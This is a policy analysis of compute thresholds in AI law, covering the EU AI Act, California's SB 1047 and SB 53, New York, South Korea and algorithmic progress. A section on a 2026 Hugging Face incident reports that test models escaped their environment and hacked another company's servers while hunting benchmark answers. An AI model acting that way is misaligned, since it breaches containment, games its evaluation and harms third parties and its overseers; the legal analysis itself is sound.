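All of this applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider first needs to know whether it has one. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. Its introductory recitals add that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. The Commission turned this into an indicative criterion that is easier to check, under which a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

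The 10^25 figure has more legal force than the 10^23 figure because it is in the Act itself, where it creates a presumption. The 10^23 figure is only in the Commission's guidelines, which explain how it intends to enforce the Act but do not bind providers, and which the EU's Court of Justice could overrule. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, the draft proposed a figure of 10^22 FLOP and would have made it a rebuttable presumption. The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider representative of those the Act should cover.

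The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND estimate, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but only about an eighth of the final one. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach 10^23. The final threshold therefore excludes many models that a reader of the recitals might expect it to include.

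The criterion covers some narrow models, such as the speech transcriber in the Commission's example. The guidelines therefore exclude models that meet the criterion but can do only a narrow set of tasks, and include models that do not meet it but are unusually versatile. Providers near the threshold still have to judge what their models can do, although the threshold was meant to simplify that question. It does save work for most providers, because they are not near it.

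### Changing the threshold

The legislature expected the 10^25 threshold to become outdated. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, calls it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" change the threshold or add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to make these changes, but it decides when they are necessary, and the article sets no schedule for reviews.

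The instrument is a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is much faster than amending the Act, which requires Parliament and the Council to agree on a new law. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII this way. If it added a benchmark to the test in Article 51, a high score could trigger notification as well.

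It is less clear which way the threshold should move. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. But the legal test follows the most advanced models, which have used more and more compute, and that is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues give two more reasons to raise it: society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous, and regulators can evaluate only so many models.

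They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. In their view, compute works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a threshold of 10^25 would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest adjusting the threshold automatically, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as training runs grow, but a company planning a run would not know it in advance, and it would depend on a figure that the company with the largest run might prefer to keep secret.

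Raising the threshold would make designation more important. With a threshold of 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below it, and so would a more efficient model that used the same compute but performed far better. The Commission would probably have to designate the better model to apply the extra duties to it. The recommendation therefore makes most sense if the regulator is good at finding capable models without notifications.

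Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not state the Commission's position. It is one of six that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, released that October. Others in the set propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities directly and to use a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The Commission could use them to develop a broader test, but they do not themselves change the law.

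Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that by spring 2026 outside experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The European Parliament and Council had another opportunity to update it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July, but amended only other parts of the Act. Article 51 still had the original figure of 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

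### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and from that date the Commission could designate models and rule on rebuttals, but for the first year it could not punish violations. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, order a model off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, although its training used almost four times the threshold compute.

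The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. This fits the approach the Commission described in published answers, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises. The AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short.

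It is also unclear how many models companies have notified, and forecasts of how many would cross the threshold differ widely. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. Erben and colleagues had cited aggressive projections of hundreds by 2026. There should be fewer notifications than there are models above the threshold worldwide, because some never reach the EU market and older ones have until 2027 to comply.

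Even the lower forecast would be a lot of work for the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That would be fewer than one person per model if 40 models were above the threshold, and fewer than one person for every five models if 200 were. The unit doesn't have to evaluate every model itself, because the Act makes providers do their own evaluations. But as the presumption covers more models, the Commission has to rely more on what companies report about themselves.

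In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 avoids the presumption, and the Commission might never have a reason to investigate.

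Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. Given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, many of those investigations would probably find an efficient developer instead of a dishonest one. They could still be worthwhile, since the Commission has the power to designate an unusually capable model just below the threshold.

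## Compute as part of a fixed legal definition: the United States and South Korea

California's frontier AI law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU uses a rebuttable presumption, but a developer in California cannot leave the category by showing that its model is weak. State officials also cannot add a model trained with less compute, even if it outperforms everything else on the market.

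A fixed definition is easy to administer. California does not need an evaluation unit to decide which models its law covers, and a developer can calculate before training whether its model will be covered. But California can correct the errors of a compute threshold only by changing the definition, whereas the European Commission can correct such errors one model at a time. It therefore matters where the 10^26 figure came from and who can replace it.

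### A provisional figure

The figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies to report to the federal government on their work on "dual-use foundation models", including their training plans, how they protected the finished parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

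The order defined these models mainly by capability. It covered models that had tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. A company could not easily tell in advance whether a planned model would fit that description. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. It also set interim thresholds of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

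The words "integer or" close a small loophole. Chips can do some training arithmetic in whole numbers, which a threshold that counts only floating-point operations, like the EU's, leaves out.

The order also applied to computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

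Heim and Koessler found that no model had officially passed 10^26 by mid-2024, so the threshold was meant for the next generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the number remained a temporary substitute in federal policy for a definition based on capability. California's legislature had used the same number before the revocation.

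### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used both compute and cost to define a "covered model". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a public database of AI laws, the model's training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started.

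Because of the second condition, a training cost above $100 million, the bill's effective compute threshold would have risen as computation got cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, so a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. The cost condition was therefore the stricter of the two from the start. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.1 years, $100 million would pay for about 5 × 10^26 operations by 2028, and the bill's yearly inflation adjustment would have raised the threshold slightly further.

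A cost test protects small companies and spares them from having to follow changes in the law as computing gets cheaper. It is an odd guide to danger, though, because a fall in chip prices can take a model below the threshold without making it any less capable. Cheaper chips also let more people train such a model, which is, if anything, a reason for more oversight.

SB 1047 also had a separate rule for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Below that amount of compute, the bill treated the result as a "derivative" of the original and left the original developer with duties for it. (The drafting went wrong here. Read literally, the definition included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone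 had altered for a few thousand dollars would not have been a derivative at all.)

From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced both compute figures by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature. If the agency had done nothing, the original figures would have stayed in force.

The bill would have required much more of developers than the federal order did. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. These requirements are hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's advice that cruder proxies should carry lighter duties, although the ban on release depended on an assessment of the particular model, not on its compute.

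Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting among other things that it regulated models by size and cost without regard to how people used them. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), found compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

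### What SB 53 covers

Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, in which four definitions build on one another:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
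- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training used a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

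The first definition excludes very large models that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather, much as the European Commission's guidelines do. Among foundation models, compute is the only criterion. Because intended compute counts, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, months before there is a model to test.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer's revenue affects only how much it has to do, whereas SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than a set amount. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report the most serious safety incidents to the state, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

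A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic and what it does if they are. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. About every three months, it must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. In effect, the law has a compute threshold that leads to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that each company sets its own capability threshold.

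Revenue is a poor measure of how much a company can afford. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells nothing yet is not a large frontier developer, even if it trains the most expensive model in the world. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify immediately, because the test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't take on the extra duties until the following January.

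The rule on modified models is simpler than SB 1047's, but it leaves a gap. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company has used only a fifth of the required amount. A court might well add the first company's share, since the definition of a frontier model does so. If it did not, neither company would be a frontier developer, and nobody would owe any duties for the model.

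The legislature narrowed the bill in its last months. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, removed provisions on models below the compute threshold, and deleted a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition. In the act's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law.

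For models above the threshold, SB 53's fixed definition does little harm because the law mostly requires companies to publish and report. A company with a harmless frontier model has to write some documents, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. In this respect, SB 53 is much closer than SB 1047 to the light filter that defenders of compute thresholds have in mind. Its weakness is that it requires no reports on models below the threshold and gives the state no power to request them.

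### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the computation cost more than $5 million. This provision was an attempt to account for the fact that a distilled model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with little training compute of its own.

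Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of $500 million in revenue, replacing the original's threshold based on compute spending. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

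Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls this the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

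Borrowing a definition saves companies from counting the same training run in several ways, but it also means that states copy each other's mistakes. The federal government chose 10^26 as a temporary figure in 2023, and New York's law will begin to apply it more than three years later. If California changes its number, New York's will not change with it.

### South Korea adds conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a set level. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act leaves the compute level to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly.

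The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if a system meets that threshold, uses the most advanced AI technology of its time, and poses risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A large training run is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model to be covered in South Korea. In California it is both, at least for foundation models. In the EU it is strictly speaking neither, because developers can rebut the classification and regulators can designate models trained with less compute. South Korea's approach protects a developer whose very large model turns out to be outdated, but it doesn't cover a small, efficient model that is dangerous, because every covered system must meet the compute threshold.

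The extra conditions also reduce the certainty that makes compute attractive. A developer can count operations in advance, but whether its system will use the most advanced technology depends on what competitors have done by then, and how widely its risks might spread is a matter of judgement. This has made little practical difference so far. When the act took effect, the ministry held that no AI system in the world met all the conditions, and it promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

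The rest of the act relies less on compute. It sets separate duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy, based on how the systems are used. A hospital system built on a small model can therefore be subject to duties in South Korea that SB 53 would not impose.

### One model under six sets of rules

A hypothetical general-purpose language model was trained from scratch with 4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B used. Its developer had $600 million in revenue last year and offers the model in every market.

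| Rules | Compute test | Other main conditions | This model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Provider may rebut the presumption | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations | None for general models | No reporting duty |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million | Not a covered model |
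| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | Not a frontier model |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology; wide and serious risks | No Article 32 duties |

Only the EU's rules apply. The developer's $600 million in revenue does not matter in California, because the revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model. If the developer later added a little over 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26, and the company would become a large frontier developer with California's full set of duties.

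The two money tests lead to different results for a company with a bigger model and a smaller business. Suppose a start-up with revenues of $50 million trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the training would cost about $84 million, so SB 1047 would not have applied. Under SB 53, the start-up is a frontier developer and must publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents.

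The whole comparison depends on a single factor of ten, which is well within the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", in which the models had left their test environment. A California State Assembly hearing paper adds that the models were looking for the answers to the benchmark they were supposed to be solving.

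California said this event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It looks like the kind of event that a frontier AI law should bring to a government's attention.

"Threshold" could refer to either of two conditions here. SB 53 requires a report only if the event involves one of the developer's frontier models, which is where the 10^26 figure applies, and only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the act defines separately. The reporting duty does not depend on release, so OpenAI would not have been excused because the models were still in testing. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model.

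The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What SB 53 makes reportable | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | The models got into another company's servers, and no injury is known |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
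| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control for a time, but no injury is known |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The legislators had foreseen the sort of behaviour in the second row. The act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. An attack that does less harm is not reportable under this heading, even if it clearly shows that the model could do more next time.

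The break-in could fall under SB 53 only through the fourth category, which requires no injury or damage. That category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test seems to have been designed to measure something else. The other conditions are harder to meet. The model must use deception to get around the developer's controls, and it can escape a test environment by exploiting a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company judging its own model has a strong incentive to conclude that it does not.

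The definition of an incident is therefore enough to explain the state's answer. The compute threshold might have produced the same answer, but that depends on how many operations OpenAI used to train the two models, which the public accounts of the incident do not establish. It is unsafe to assume that a leading model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even if both models were far above that threshold, the break-in would still have fallen outside the first three categories, and lowering the threshold to 10^23 would not have obliged OpenAI to report it.

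Under SB 1047, by contrast, the compute and cost tests would have decided whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. It did not require that anyone be hurt. The break-in would very probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it if the models were covered. According to Pho, Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

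California took action against OpenAI even though the company fell outside the reporting duty. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the start of October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta had subpoenaed the company for more information about the security of its models. Bonta sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards at OpenAI led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can uncover a good deal, but it comes months after the event, and the Attorney General has to know that something happened, which he did in this case because OpenAI had announced it.

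### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the act before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change of position is some evidence that OpenAI found the existing duties bearable. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would accept a different compute threshold, because a developer that expects to be covered anyway loses nothing when the threshold is lowered to include its smaller competitors.

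Newsom responded on 18 September with an order to state agencies to develop new safety rules, which Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, set against the governor's veto of a tougher law two years earlier. Two months later the Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The main recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

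- The state, and not the companies, should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

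These headline recommendations would make the 10^26 figure matter less, rather than replace it with another number. A baseline for all AI companies would also bind the developer of the 4 × 10^25 model. A cap on recursive self-improvement would apply to what a company does with a model, regardless of the compute used to train it. Wider incident reporting would directly address the reason the Hugging Face break-in was left out.

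The first recommendation would probably bring back the problem of sorting companies in another form. If "all AI companies" includes a five-person start-up that adapts an open model to answer questions about parking permits, independent testing at every stage would burden it heavily and add very little safety. The state would need lighter standards for some companies, and a rule for deciding which ones. Compute would again be a candidate for that rule, with the same advantages and the same errors. The recommendations also can't bind anyone without legislation, and as of early December 2026 California still had the 2025 definitions.

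SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The act sets a target for each definition. The definition of a frontier model, for instance, should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This is a relative standard, much like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed compute threshold can meet it only for a while.

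According to its page about the review, the California Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Those last three factors favour compute. They are close to the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for it, and a test based on measured capability does badly on the first. A department that follows its instructions is therefore more likely to recommend changing the number of operations, or adding a second test, than abandoning compute. Federal law gives the department little help, because the order that supplied the original figure is no longer in force and Congress has not passed the bills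 that might replace it.

The review is slower than the EU's delegated acts and weaker than the power that SB 1047 would have given the Government Operations Agency. The department can only recommend changes. The threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature acts, and a developer planning a training run in 2027 cannot know whether it will.

For its first review, the department said it would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Later comments might not have helped much, because the three definitions under review all concern which models and companies the law covers, and "critical safety incident" is not among them.

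## How better algorithms move capability below a fixed line

As algorithms improve, developers can build increasingly capable models while staying just below a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold, including some whose models are no longer advanced. As the threshold ages, it therefore becomes more likely both to miss advanced models and to cover ones that aren't.

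Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the EU's threshold for as long as that threshold stays at 10^25. By the estimates below, a developer would need only about 5 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train an equally capable model in December 2026. The AI Act would presume that Llama 3.1 405B has systemic risk, but not that the new model does.

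### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress includes better model designs, better ways of adjusting the parameters and, in most estimates, better training data. Researchers usually measure it by choosing a level of performance and working out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition, with the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, as the chosen level. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

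Progress in language models has been faster. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is roughly a threefold reduction each year.

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate, using their scale of general capability. They assumed that a model's position on the scale depends on compute and methods in this way:

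C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k says how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the developer's methods. For k, Ho and colleagues used their slope from the three Llama generations, an average of 0.39 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of models at the frontier and looked at how fast the remainder, b, was rising. It rose by about 0.30 points a year, so a year of better methods was worth about three quarters of a tenfold increase in compute:

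10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6

Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But it depends heavily on k, and the three Llama generations give very different results:

| Source of k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5 times | 2 to 10 | 17 months |
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 | 20 months |
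| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 | 9 months |

Llama 3.1 gives the highest rate because its larger models gained the least from their extra compute, so methods must account for more of the improvement over time. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three generations, the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year.

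The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as runs get larger. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, the compute needed for a given capability falls below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP faster than experiments on small models would suggest. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

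### From yearly rates to months

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

12 × log(10) / log(g) months

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 after about 15 months, or after about 25 months if the cut is threefold. This tenfold reduction matters in law because it equals the gap between the American and European thresholds.

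President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure at the end of October 2023, 37 months before December 2026. If methods improved threefold a year, a capability that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At sixfold a year, it would need about 4 × 10^23. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the savings keep multiplying however small the training run gets.

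Such rates are averages for the field, and individual developers can be far ahead or behind. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. Progress at sixfold a year would account for only a factor of about two over the five months between the models. Most of the gap came from differences in the two companies' methods, so a regulator who adjusted a threshold perfectly for the average rate of progress would still have missed DeepSeek-V3.

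### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence that capability has moved below the American threshold came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, are also the first two names on the 2020 paper that set out the 6ND estimate.

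Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress and thinks compute is an insufficient indicator of capability. The article was mainly about whether AI companies should use pretraining loss to agree on limits.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the disclosed figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. A figure covering only pretraining would be much less informative, because California's SB 53 also counts later reinforcement learning.

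It is less clear which models the disclosure covers. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's 2026 releases included small models such as Haiku 5.5 that probably came nowhere near 10^26. Some models below the threshold did advance the frontier, but a model that led in the spring could be well behind by November. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models used less. Nesov is an outsider, but these guesses fit Anthropic's wording.

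The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic's strongest model falls outside SB 53. Nor does it show that Anthropic does, since training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the act requires release and incident reports only for frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a world-leading Claude model without owing a release report if efficient training kept that model's compute at or below 10^26 operations.

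According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. A threshold of 10^26 might then eventually cover none of the leading developers' models.

Past trends alone would not produce that result. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 points a year, while better methods with constant compute added about 0.30. A developer that stayed at 10^26 while its rivals kept increasing their compute would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 points a year, or five to six months of progress after the first year. For Kaplan to be right, methods would have to improve faster than they did up to 2025, or rivals would have to increase their compute more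 slowly. Methods could improve faster if AI systems do a growing share of the research.

### The proposal to lower the threshold

机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a 10^25 FLOP threshold for large developers. The disclosure supports that proposal because a 10^26 FLOP threshold misses some models that the company itself considers frontier.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November that the proposed figure is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). It would therefore apply rules meant for the most advanced AI to weaker models. Smaller firms would also find the costs harder to absorb than large laboratories would, which could help established companies.

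The figure of 10^27 FLOP is a good approximation for the largest training runs. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model, based on data from Epoch AI, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 94 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. But four days after Sacks made the comparison, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the threshold. The comparison therefore does not hold for leading models in general.

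Sacks's point about cost is stronger. If prices have kept falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run now costs about $3 million, which many start-ups can afford. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no other condition would apply to many of them.

Anthropic's proposal, however, applies to large developers, so its effect on small firms depends on how the law defines "large". SB 53's test of $500 million in yearly revenue would exempt a start-up with revenues of $50 million from the heavier duties, whatever the compute threshold. A lower threshold would most likely affect established companies with weaker models, and their burden would depend on the duties. Publishing a safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, but mandatory outside testing before every release could cost a lot.

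The proposal is also less strict than it looks. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, or 25 months at threefold, but the American threshold is 37 months old. By either estimate, a developer just below 10^25 in December 2026 can build a more capable model than a developer just below 10^26 could in October 2023.

### More models above the threshold

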